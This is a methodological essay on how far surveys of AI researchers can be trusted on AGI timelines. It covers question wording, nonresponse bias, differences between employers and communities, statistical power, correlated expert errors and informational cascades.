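The critical post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had asked panelists "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. Their answers were predicted vote shares, but the institute had reported them as the probabilities of the scenarios.

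A vote share and a probability can differ greatly. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" because AI's novels impress them so much. That expert answers 23% but sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". Another expert sees a 30% chance of spectacular progress, and expects 75% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 1% if it doesn't. This expert also answers about 23% (0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 1%).

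If an expert expects an average vote share of 23%, the probability that at least half of the panel will choose "rapid" cannot exceed 23 ÷ 50, or 46%, because those cases alone would otherwise push the average above 23%. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from zero to 46%, too wide a range to show whether experts broadly accept or reject the labs' view of 2030.

The predicted share would equal the probability if every panelist were sure to vote the same way. Panelists could come close to such agreement on a clear-cut event, such as a rocket reaching orbit. Such agreement is unlikely here because each scenario combines several achievements, and AI could match the rapid scenario in software but the slow one in fiction.

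The institute accepted the criticism and reworded the report and the post, which now give the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose each scenario. The blogger titotal, who had discussed the problem with the institute, published a full explanation of the error. *A major flaw* also cites a 2023 survey by the institute in which different wording had produced different estimates.

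The 2026 question about AGI doesn't have this flaw. It also refers to a future vote, but panelists gave the probability that more than half would agree, so the institute can properly report 80% as a probability. Organisers use such votes because terms like "AGI" and "rapid progress" have no agreed measurement, and a vote at least gives each forecast a checkable outcome. But panelists must then predict one another's opinions as well as the technology.

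### Tasks and occupations

The largest survey of AI researchers' timelines shows how much a question's wording matters, even when the results are reported accurately. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about when such machines would be possible, whether or not anyone used them.

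| What machines can do better and more cheaply than people | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

These answers are in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. People also do some tasks that belong to no occupation, so the date for occupations should be the same as the date for tasks or earlier, but the respondents as a group placed it 69 years later.

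The inconsistency looks larger in years than in probabilities, because the forecast for occupations rises so slowly that a small change in probability moves the date by decades. A straight line between that forecast's two points in the table gives a probability of about 15% in 2047, the year the forecast for tasks reaches 50%. The gap between 15% and 50% is still a serious disagreement between groups of researchers from the same field, and it is too large to be explained by random differences between the groups.

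Respondents asked about "every task" may have pictured separate activities such as translating a page or reading a scan, many of which AI had recently got better at, while those asked about "every occupation" may have pictured a surgeon or a judge, whose work also involves responsibility, physical skill and other people's trust. Respondents who forecast occupations also considered several particular ones first, which may have reminded them of obstacles. Those who forecast tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which should have made their dates somewhat earlier. None of these differences easily explains the 69-year gap between the forecasts.

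The gap between answers about "tasks" and answers about "occupations" is a good reason to doubt that a typical respondent had a settled view of when AGI would arrive. The change in wording should have had little effect on anyone who had thought carefully about the subject. Many respondents probably formed an estimate on the spot, using whatever examples came to mind. Their work also gave them little practice at long-range forecasting, since someone can train excellent image models without ever having to predict where the field will be in twenty years.

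This inconsistency weakens the case for using 2047 as a baseline and expecting lab leaders to justify departing from it. It doesn't make the lab leaders' own dates more reliable. They also choose definitions that suit them, and they might give equally inconsistent answers if asked both questions. Insiders who think about AGI every day may have more settled views, but those views can still be wrong.

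Wording matters less when researchers compare groups that answered the same question. If the word "occupation" makes everyone's dates later by a similar amount, a difference between two groups will remain visible. Comparing Hassabis's podcast or newspaper statements with a survey median is less reliable, because he chose his own terms and the survey's respondents did not. Comparisons between surveys can also be misleading. The AI Impacts question covered physical work, which LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out, so LEAP's target should be easier to reach. LEAP experts nevertheless gave a later median date, even assuming that AGI arrives this century. This doesn't show that the field became more sceptical between 2023 and 2026, because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

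In the AI Impacts survey of late 2023, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task, including physical ones, by 2027. That chance is large enough to justify urgent preparation. It also shows that researchers outside the AI labs considered very early arrival possible, although most thought it unlikely.

### Who chooses to answer

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited took part, so a selection effect could have skewed the results. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Suppose a third of all those invited expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047. If 22% of them replied and 11% of the others did, the overall response rate would be about 15%, and half of the respondents would expect it by 2047. The survey's median would then be 2047, even though two-thirds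 of those invited did not expect it by then.

Grace and her co-authors took steps to limit this problem and later checked for signs of it. They found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes a large distortion less likely. But they could only compare response rates using traits they knew for everyone they invited, and they cannot know what people who never replied think about AGI. The bias could also run the other way if researchers who expect AGI soon are too busy working on it to respond.

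### Doubts about scaling

In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey that appears to contradict the labs. According to TechSpot, 76% of the 475 respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding more computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI. The survey accompanied a study in which 24 experienced researchers, led by the society's president, Francesca Rossi, reviewed 17 topics in AI. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in academia and just over half were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

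The result concerns a method and gives no date, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of researchers expect AGI to be far away. Yann LeCun would presumably count among the 76%, yet he thinks human-level AI is possible within about a decade by other means. A respondent who thought AGI needed one more discovery, and that someone would make it in 2027, could also have answered "very unlikely".

The respondents' view challenges Amodei's argument, because he bases his forecast on the continuation of scaling laws. The respondents can accept that those laws will hold and still doubt that scaling will lead to AGI. A model could keep improving steadily at predicting text or passing tests yet lack an ability that AGI requires, such as learning a new job from a few weeks of experience.

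The strength of the challenge depends on what respondents took "current" to mean. When they answered, labs were starting to add large amounts of reinforcement learning to models that had previously learned mostly by predicting text. A lab researcher might call this another form of scaling, since developers again get better results from more computing power, while an academic might call it a new method. If the academic is right, AGI could arrive through reinforcement learning without proving the 76% wrong.

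The answer categories also hide differences in confidence. "Unlikely" could mean 5% to one person and 40% to another, and someone who gives scaling a 40% chance of producing AGI is much closer to Amodei's view than to a firm sceptic's. Sample size is a smaller problem, since a random sample of 475 AI researchers would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. But the respondents volunteered, and most came from universities, so the survey is better evidence of doubt among academics than of opinion in the labs.

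### Surveys that ask for opinions instead of dates

Other surveys have asked AI researchers what they want or fear. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. He concluded that unease about the pace of development had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. If the respondents are typical of the field, many researchers outside the labs share the concerns of the lab employees who asked that summer for ways to pace AI research. But people who are worried about AI have more reason to answer a survey about its dangers, so the result is better evidence of the field's views if a large share of those invited took part.

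Support for a slowdown is a poor guide to when surveyed researchers expect AGI, just as it is for lab staff. A researcher may expect AGI in 2060 and still want a slowdown because criminals already use today's models to break into hospital computer systems. Concern about self-improving systems is closer to the labs' own forecasts, but a researcher can have that concern just by believing self-improvement is possible and dangerous, without expecting it by any particular date.

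A University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and deliberately did not ask for forecasts. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team reports that the answers were very different from the long-term, existential fears that dominate public debate. It says the value of these answers "lay not in their predictive power", but in showing how the people closest to the technology see its risks. The team had expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's, but found surprising agreement, particularly about which risks matter most.

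The team objects to surveys of predictions because they hide the uncertainty and variety that are normal in science. A headline such as "AI researchers expect AGI by 2047" makes thousands of people with conflicting views sound as if they confidently agree. The team also thinks that a few powerful people, some of them heads of AI companies, drown out the range of views among researchers, as Tech Brew (2025) reports. A survey that produces one early date can make this worse by making it seem that the whole field supports the views of those few people.

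This objection applies more to how people report surveys than to forecasting. LEAP panelists give probabilities for several dates, so a reader can see that a typical expert's range covers decades. If organisers also published the spread of individual answers, readers could see how much the experts disagree. Experts' answers to an open question about their worries show variety but give almost no information about when they expect AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 might still name disinformation as the biggest worry because it is already happening.

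The UCL team also concludes that in AI "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people further from the technology find it more impressive and are surer of what it will do. If this held inside the industry, lab researchers should be less certain about AGI than outsiders. Chief executives' confident forecasts seem to contradict this, although a chief executive may be further from daily research than an academic who trains models. The team's evidence cannot show whether the pattern holds inside the industry, because it mainly compares researchers with the public, and nearly all researchers are close to the technology by comparison.

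Its reasons for doubting researchers' skill as forecasters also apply to lab staff. Most of the technical staff at OpenAI or Anthropic trained as AI researchers, and many published at the conferences AI Impacts sampled. If skill at building AI gives academics no special ability to predict AGI, lab staff would need some other advantage for their predicted dates to deserve more weight, such as access to results that academics have not seen.

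## Whether forecasts differ by employer

If working at a frontier lab changes people's forecasts, lab staff should answer the same question differently from other experts. LEAP offers one of the few such comparisons, and it found almost no difference between broad types of expert, including people who work in the AI industry. But few of the industry experts work at frontier labs, so the result is much weaker evidence about insiders than about the industry as a whole.

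### LEAP's comparison of four groups

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* analyses answers from 339 experts in the panel's first three waves. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited computer scientists using citation counts and top-rated conference papers, economists mainly using their publications, and policy staff through think tanks. It found industry staff in the author lists of large AI models and records of well-funded AI companies. It then sorted everyone by current employer, so a well-cited computer scientist who had moved to a lab counted as industry. The groups had 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy staff.

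The institute compared the four groups on 68 forecasts. These came from only 14 questions, because many questions asked about several years and for low, middle and high estimates. The subjects included hard mathematics problems, robotaxi trips, drug discovery and electricity use. For each forecast, the institute tested all six pairs of groups to see whether one group's answers tended to be higher than the other's, which made 408 tests. It found a significant difference at the 5% level in 32 of them (7.8%), which it considered "similar to what you would expect from chance".

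The 32 significant results out of 408 tests are consistent with either no differences between the groups or a few small ones. Chance alone would produce about 20 (5% of 408). If the tests were independent, 32 or more would occur only about 1% of the time, which would be good reason to think that some of the groups differ. But the tests overlap heavily. An economist who expects robotaxis to spread quickly will probably give high numbers for both 2027 and 2030, and both answers are used in the comparisons with all three other groups. If the 408 tests amounted to 34 independent ones, each counted 12 times, the number of false positives would typically differ from 20 by about 15, so 32 would be unremarkable.

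The institute's other comparisons give a better sense of what 7.8% means.

| Groups compared | Number of people | Forecasts with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and the public | 339 and about 1,400 | about 91% |
| Experts and superforecasters | 339 and 60 | about 31% |
| Pairs of expert groups | 68 to 119 in each group | 7.8% |

The top row is a poor benchmark because the public sample is so large that even slight differences are statistically significant. The comparison with superforecasters is fairer, since there were only 60 of them and the test was about as sensitive as one between two expert groups. Even so, differences appeared four times as often as they did between expert groups. This is fairly good evidence that LEAP's economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy staff make similar forecasts on average. It counts against the common picture of sceptical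 economists and excited industry staff, at least among people who agree to join such a panel.

Groups with similar average forecasts can be sharply divided internally. The policy group includes staff of the AI Now Institute, a prominent critic of the AI industry's claims, and of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk from AI. If their forecasts lie at opposite extremes, their average could still match the economists'. Across the whole panel, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. The type of work experts do seems to explain little of the disagreement between them.

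### How few of the panel work at frontier labs

Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at the five companies that the institute counts as leading: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. Another 21 worked for other companies with large models or large funding, or had contributed to a leading model. The remaining 35 came from sources such as lists of computer science authors and recommendations from people already invited. The well-funded companies on the recruitment list included Waymo, which runs robotaxis, and Anduril, which makes weapons. An engineer at either company may know a lot about AI without having seen an unreleased language model.

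This mixture could hide a real difference between lab staff and everyone else. Suppose the 20 people at leading companies expect faster progress than other experts by half a standard deviation. (Standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, and about two-thirds of answers usually lie within one standard deviation of the average.) If the other 56 industry respondents think like the rest of the panel, the industry average is only 0.13 standard deviations higher (20/76 × 0.5). A test comparing 76 industry staff with 76 computer scientists would detect a difference of that size about 13% of the time. Even if the 20 differed by a full standard deviation, the test would detect a difference only about 37% of the time. LEAP could easily have found what it did even if lab staff think quite differently from other experts.

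Comparing the 20 directly with about 300 other experts would avoid this dilution, but 20 is a small number. The chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size is its power. Measured in standard deviations, the random error in the difference between the two averages is:

√(1/20 + 1/300) ≈ 0.23

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 times this error, or about 0.45 standard deviations. A true difference of 0.5 is barely above that threshold, so random variation would often push the observed difference below it. The test would detect the true difference about 58% of the time. The same calculation gives the following results for larger samples of lab staff, assuming that answers follow a bell curve.

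| Lab staff, compared with 300 others | Power for a quarter of a standard deviation | Power for half | Power for a full one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 58% | 99% |
| 50 | 37% | 91% | over 99% |
| 100 | 58% | 99% | over 99% |
| 200 | 78% | over 99% | over 99% |

LEAP's question about "rapid progress" by 2030 illustrates these sizes. The middle half of experts predicted that between 10% and 30% of the panel would choose that scenario, which suggests a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Half of that, about 7 points, would be the gap if lab staff predicted 30% on average and other experts predicted 23%. A direct comparison could easily miss such a gap, but even with 20 people it would very probably reveal one of 15 points or more. If typical lab employees were as confident as their chief executives sound, LEAP's data could probably show it, but the institute reports only tests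 that compare the four broad groups.

### Which lab staff answered

The institute also tracked staff at the ten labs behind the 20 models trained with the most computing power, a slightly different group of insiders. They made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, so they were about 40% as likely to take part as other invitees. LEAP pays experts about $167 per survey, which may be too little to attract someone on a frontier lab's salary, and some staff may worry about revealing confidential work.

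To correct for this, the institute gave more weight to groups that had responded less, a standard method in opinion polling. Lab staff then made up 16% of the weighted sample, so each of them counted roughly twice as much as another respondent. Weighting can correct the share of lab staff in the sample, but not for differences between those who replied and those who didn't. If the researchers most convinced that AGI is near were too busy to reply, doubling the weight of their less convinced colleagues would not make up for the missing answers. In any case, the institute ran its 408 tests on unweighted answers.

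The choice of questions is another reason for caution. None of the 68 forecasts was a date for AGI, and a researcher at OpenAI has no obvious advantage in predicting robotaxi trips or how many adults will use AI for companionship. Private information should matter most on questions about what models can do, such as their scores on mathematics problems, but a count across all 14 questions can hide a difference on two or three. When the Forecasting Research Institute later published the panel's AGI dates, it gave results for experts and superforecasters, but not for each type of employer.

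### AI company staff in other surveys

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) recruited employees of AI companies as a separate group for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 industry staff and 25 policy staff, who spent about eight hours on the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. Most of the results, however, combine industry and policy staff as "AI experts". The median AI expert gave a 15% chance to a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and the median economist gave 10%.

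The two groups differed more on the economic effects of such progress. If the rapid scenario came true, the median AI expert expected the US economy to grow by 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, while the median economist expected 3.5%. At the higher rate the economy doubles about every 13 years, and at the lower rate about every 20. Working close to AI may affect people's views of its economic effects more than their views of how fast it will improve. But economists' training could explain the gap just as well, since many cited the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity.

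Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between groups are small compared with disagreement within them, but a gap that is small in this sense can still matter. If lab staff and professors gave median AGI dates ten years apart, and individual dates in each group had a standard deviation of 25 years, the gap would be only 0.4 standard deviations but would still change what a government should do this decade. With only 27 industry staff to compare with 69 economists, the study had about a 60% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, hardly better than LEAP's chance with its 20 lab employees.

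LEAP's panelists answered a shorter version of the same survey in February 2026. The median probability given to the rapid scenario was 23% among industry and policy staff combined, 20% among economists and 15% among computer scientists. If technical skill made people expect fast progress, computer scientists should have given a higher figure than economists, because their training is the closest to lab researchers' of any outside group. Their lower figure slightly favours explanations based on access or shared belief over one based on better reading of public evidence. The evidence is weak because the groups' answers overlapped heavily and the combined figure doesn't show whether industry staff or policy staff raised it.

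The AI Impacts surveys could provide a cleaner comparison, because a professor and an OpenAI employee with papers at the same conference receive the same invitation. But the headline forecast dates combine university and company researchers. Separating the two groups would also be too crude, since most companies that employ AI researchers, including banks and carmakers, do not train frontier models.

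Age and experience complicate comparisons between employers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that in AI Impacts' first survey, researchers with less time in the field tended to give earlier dates for human-level AI, as did those with fewer citations. In the 2026 economic study, about nine in ten industry respondents were under 45, compared with about six in ten economists. If young researchers expect AGI sooner wherever they work, forecasts from a company with mostly young researchers will be early even if the job itself has no effect.

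Interviews suggest a clearer divide than the surveys do. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that every participant from a frontier company was actively considering scenarios in which AI automates AI research, while academics often gave them little thought. But people can take a scenario seriously without thinking it likely, so the two groups may still make similar forecasts.

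Published surveys of a single company's staff are rare. In 2023 Conjecture, a London start-up working on AI safety, asked its employees when they expected AGI. The 18 usable answers clustered at 2030 and 2035, well before 2047, the median that AI Impacts' respondents gave later that year for machines able to do every task. The preference for round years suggests rough guesses, and 18 people from one small company are a poor guide to the industry. But Conjecture was not training the world's most capable models, so its staff did not need private results from such models to expect AGI early. Many had presumably joined because they already thought AGI was near and dangerous. Similar forecasts from staff at OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore not be enough to show that those staff had relied on private information.

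### Community as a rival to employer

The Conjecture survey suggests that a person's timeline may be more closely related to the people they associate with than to their employer. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom found a similar pattern in 2012 and 2013, when they asked several groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Attendees of AGI conferences gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance, while respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors gave 2050. No company had anything like today's frontier models at the time, so private access to them cannot explain the difference. People who thought AGI was achievable had more reason to attend a conference about it, and they met others there who agreed. They had also probably thought about the question for longer, which could have made them better informed.

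The community that matters most for LEAP is Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest risks to humanity. People with ties to the movement made up 14% of those invited to LEAP but 28% of respondents, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as other invitees. Some may have already known the institute, since Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to the movement, helped fund the panel.

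The institute reduced the weight of these respondents to match their share of invitees and saw no meaningful change in the overall results. This is only weak evidence that community makes no difference. Weighting cut their share of the sample from 28% to 12%. If they had expected faster progress than others by half a standard deviation, this cut would have lowered the panel's average by only 0.08 standard deviations (0.16 × 0.5). Weighting also raised the share of lab staff from 8% to 16%. If lab staff had expected faster progress by the same amount, that would have raised the average by 0.04, leaving a net fall of 0.04. This is close to the average changes of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations that the institute reports. Both groups could therefore differ noticeably from the rest of the panel without weighting having much effect on the overall results.

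LEAP's data could test the effect of community much better than the effect of employer. About 95 of the 339 experts had ties to Effective Altruism and about 244 did not. With groups of that size, a test would detect a difference of half a standard deviation about 98% of the time, compared with 58% for the 20 people at leading companies. If an analyst ran both tests and found a difference only by community, the effect of employer might still be just as large, but the panel might have too few lab staff to show it.

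The institute's definition of these ties is also a problem because it includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or on risks to humanity's survival, as well as anyone who identifies with the movement or whose employer has received money from it. People who think AGI is a century away have less reason to choose such work, so the definition itself would partly create a link between "community" and early dates. Membership of a group joined before the person had any view on AI, such as a student society, would be a better measure of social influence.

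Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that their answers put them in two clusters: those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The experts least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

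That pattern has at least two plausible explanations. People may become worried because they learn the arguments, which would make familiarity a form of knowledge. Or worried people may seek out a community where everyone learns the same terms. Field's clusters also concern risk, and someone can regard AI as an uncontrollable agent and still expect AGI in 2060. Still, the clusters suggest that a researcher's general picture of AI is worth recording alongside their employer.

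A survey of a single community cannot measure how belonging to it affects forecasts, because it includes no outsiders. A 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders has this limitation. Such a sample could still be used to compare employers, since its members belong to roughly the same community but work in different places. If safety researchers at labs gave earlier dates than those at universities and charities, shared membership could not easily explain the gap. But if 20 of the 59 worked at labs, the comparison would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about 44% of the time.

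The most useful comparison would group both lab staff and outsiders by whether they have ties to the movement. If community produces early dates, lab staff without ties should give dates similar to those of outsiders without ties, whereas they should give earlier ones if work at a lab is the cause. LEAP records both employer and ties, but has only about 27 respondents from the ten top labs. If ties were as common among them as in the rest of the panel, about eight would have them, far too few to compare with the other 19.

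### What a decisive survey would need

A better survey would choose people at random from complete staff lists at several frontier labs and get answers from most of them. If 60% of those chosen at a lab replied, and half of the respondents expected AGI by 2030, the share among everyone chosen would be between 30% and 70%, depending on what the others thought. LEAP invited up to 1,640 people through its industry lists, and 57 took part, a rate of about 3.5%. At that rate, if half of the respondents expected AGI by 2030, the share among everyone chosen could be anywhere from about 2% to 98%. Either extreme would be unlikely, but ruling it out would require assumptions about the people who didn't respond.

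The survey would also need many more people from labs than LEAP has. Researchers need about 250 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between them. Comparing three labs and one group of outsiders would require about 1,000 people. Comparing the labs separately matters because, if forecasts reflect private information, people at the labs with the strongest unreleased models should predict the earliest dates, while a shared industry culture could produce similar dates at every lab.

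The outsiders should be as similar to lab staff as possible. Computer science professors as a group are a poor match, because many have never trained a large language model. Researchers who turned down an offer from a frontier lab would be much better, since the lab had judged them skilled enough to hire. They may have declined because they doubted that AGI was near, so the survey would need a question about what they believed when they decided. Lab staff should answer the same question about the time before they joined, though forecasts they wrote down then would be better evidence, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were.

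All respondents should give probabilities for the same dates and the same definition of AGI. Because the "tasks" and "occupations" wordings produced forecasts 69 years apart, researchers would be wise to assign the two wordings at random within each group. Respondents should also forecast some results due within a year, so that researchers can later check whether the groups that disagreed about AGI also differed in accuracy.

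The most informative comparison may be between colleagues at the same lab. Some employees can use the strongest unreleased models and see the results of training runs, while others of similar age, skill and pay cannot. If those with access predict earlier dates than their colleagues, but predicted similar dates before they had access, private information becomes a strong explanation. If both groups predict the same early dates that they expected before they were hired, selection is a better explanation. The survey would have to record each person's access, shareholdings, experience and community ties separately from their rank to make these comparisons.

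Employees would also need to trust that their managers could never see individual answers, since a forecast might reveal a confidential result or embarrass a company that is raising money. An independent organisation could run the survey and publish only group results. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* under their own names show that many lab staff will state a view on AI's future when they think it matters. It may be harder to persuade the companies to share their staff lists and say who has access to what.

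## How much agreement among experts is worth

Suppose a survey found that 800 of 1,000 lab employees expected AGI by 2030. Their agreement would be very strong evidence if each had reached that forecast alone, from different evidence, but it would be worth no more than one colleague's opinion if all 800 had taken the forecast from that colleague. Statisticians and economists have worked out much about the cases in between, and their work shows that the number of people who agree is a poor guide to how much evidence the group has.

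### The effective number of independent opinions

Averaging many people's estimates works because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Errors in the same direction do not. Experts who share data, methods or training tend to make some of the same mistakes, which statisticians call correlated errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of experts with correlated errors is worth only as much as a smaller group of independent ones. If n experts are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, the equivalent number of independent experts is:

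n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A correlation of 0 means one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means they all make the same error. For 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3 independent experts.

The number is so low because the experts share part of their error, and averaging removes only the part that is particular to each expert. If each error has variance v (the square of its standard deviation), the average of n independent errors has variance v/n. If the errors have correlation r, that variance rises to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The formula gives the number of independent experts whose average would be equally uncertain. As n grows, that number approaches a ceiling of 1/r.

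| Correlation of errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Suppose each expert's date for AGI is typically wrong by ten years. If their errors were independent, the average of 100 experts' dates would typically be wrong by one year. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average would typically be wrong by about five and a half years, and asking 1,000 experts would hardly improve it.

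No one can yet measure this correlation for AGI dates. In other fields, experts' judgements often correlate well above 0.3. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated* cites a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages, with an average correlation of 0.60. Studies of medical experts found 0.76 to 0.79, and studies of economic models found 0.82 to 0.96. Some of that similarity may arise because good judges all get close to the truth, so the correlation of their errors, which the formula requires, could be lower.

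Experts can make the same mistakes without using the same data. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert forms an opinion by weighing several indicators, and the correlation between the indicators largely determines how similar the opinions are. If one researcher judges AI progress only by test scores, another judges it only by computing power, and neither misreads the measure, a correlation of 0.9 between the two measures will produce a correlation of 0.9 between their forecasts. Test scores, computing power and lab revenue have all risen together in recent years, so researchers who cite different charts may be relying on much the same evidence.

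The best way to add information is to ask people who are likely to make different mistakes. Adding ten more employees to 100 lab staff whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 raises the effective number of independent opinions by less than 0.01. Ten equally accurate people from another field, with the same correlation among themselves but errors unrelated to the lab's, would add 2.7 and nearly double the total. Real outsiders would add less, because they read many of the same papers and news reports as lab staff. Still, a small group of economists or historians could contribute more than another hundred engineers, provided they aren't much less accurate individually.

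### How a group can settle on the wrong answer

The formula takes the correlation as given. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains one way it can arise among people who are honest, rational and under no pressure to conform. In an informational cascade, each person does best to follow the choices of those before them, whatever their own evidence suggests.

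Suppose researchers at a lab take turns predicting whether AGI will come "soon" or "late". Each hears the earlier answers but not the reasons for them. Both outcomes are equally likely at the start, and each researcher has separate private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time.

Ann answers first and has only her own evidence, so her answer reveals which way it points. Suppose she answers "soon". If Bob's evidence also points to "soon", he agrees with her. If it points to "late", the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

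Suppose Bob says "soon" too. Carol knows that Ann's evidence pointed to "soon" and that Bob's probably did, which makes "soon" about 75% likely. If her own evidence points to "late", that probability falls only to about 57%, so she still says "soon". She would say "soon" whatever her evidence was, so Dan, who comes next, learns nothing from her answer. He and everyone after him are in the same position as Carol. A thousand researchers could end up saying "soon" because of Ann's evidence and one coin toss.

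Suppose AGI will in fact come late. The chance that Ann and Bob both say "soon" is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½), or 19.5%. The chance that they both say "late" is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½), or 59.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, so their answers cancel out and Carol is in the same position Ann was. About 25% of cascades therefore settle on the wrong answer, since 19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5) ≈ 0.25.

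If the researchers shared their evidence instead of just their answers, a large group of them would almost never be wrong. The table compares how often the last person to answer is right in each case.

| Number of researchers | Last person sees everyone's evidence | Last person hears only earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% |
| 25 | 98% | 75% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 75% |

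A respected colleague who speaks first can make a cascade worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of this research, gives an example. If Ann speaks first and is right 71% of the time, and everyone else is right 70% of the time, Bob, who speaks second, should defer to her even when his own evidence disagrees. So should everyone after him, and the group is right only 71% of the time, less often than if Ann had been no better than her colleagues. A lab whose chief scientist speaks first at every meeting risks this problem. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, prevented it by having judges vote in reverse order of seniority.

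An overconfident colleague can help a group reach the right answer. If Bob slightly overrates his own evidence, he will follow it where he would otherwise have tossed a coin. When the others know this about him, they can infer his evidence from his answer, and the group's chance of settling on the right answer rises from 75% to 81%. A lab can therefore benefit from a researcher who argues too confidently for a late AGI date, even if that researcher turns out to be wrong.

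The model fits some statements about AGI better than others. Cascades depend on coarse choices, such as "soon" or "late", that hide most of what a person knows. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades generally do not form when people can adjust their answers slightly to reflect their evidence. A researcher who hears colleagues say 60% and then answers 52% reveals some doubt. Decisions to join a lab or sign an open letter are coarse, and so are round dates such as 2030 and 2035, which Conjecture's staff favoured. Lab staff also discuss their reasons, which brings them closer to the table's middle column. However, the survey cites field experiments in which even professional traders in Chicago followed other people's mistakes instead of their own information.

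### What happens when people see each other's estimates

Most forecasters know roughly what their colleagues expect before they give a date. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how such knowledge affects a group. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, factual questions that few could answer exactly, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006 (198). Each student answered every question five times, alone in a cubicle, and earned money only for accuracy.

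For some questions, the students saw no one else's answers between rounds. For others, they saw either the group's average or all 12 individual estimates. When they saw either, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The right answer also tended to end up closer to the edge of the group's range. Yet the students' confidence rose more than it did when they saw no one else's answers.

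Experts' predictions can converge without their average becoming more accurate. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2044, and two researchers separately predict 2030 and 2050. Their average is 2040, four years too early, but their range includes the right year. After they talk, they predict 2039 and 2041. The average is still 2040, but the range no longer includes 2044. An outsider who treats the range as a measure of uncertainty will now be far too confident.

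Each researcher in this example has become more accurate, with errors of five and three years instead of fourteen and six. The psychologist Farrell found the same improvement among individuals in the Zurich data, which is a fair objection to calling social influence simply harmful. In *Reply to Farrell* (2011), the experimenters answered that individual estimates can improve alongside "collective tunnel vision". They added that the students reported their confidence before learning how much they had earned, so they had no feedback to justify becoming more confident. An insider's conversations with colleagues may help someone who hears from only that insider, but such conversations are a problem for someone using the spread of many insiders' forecasts to judge how uncertain the date is.

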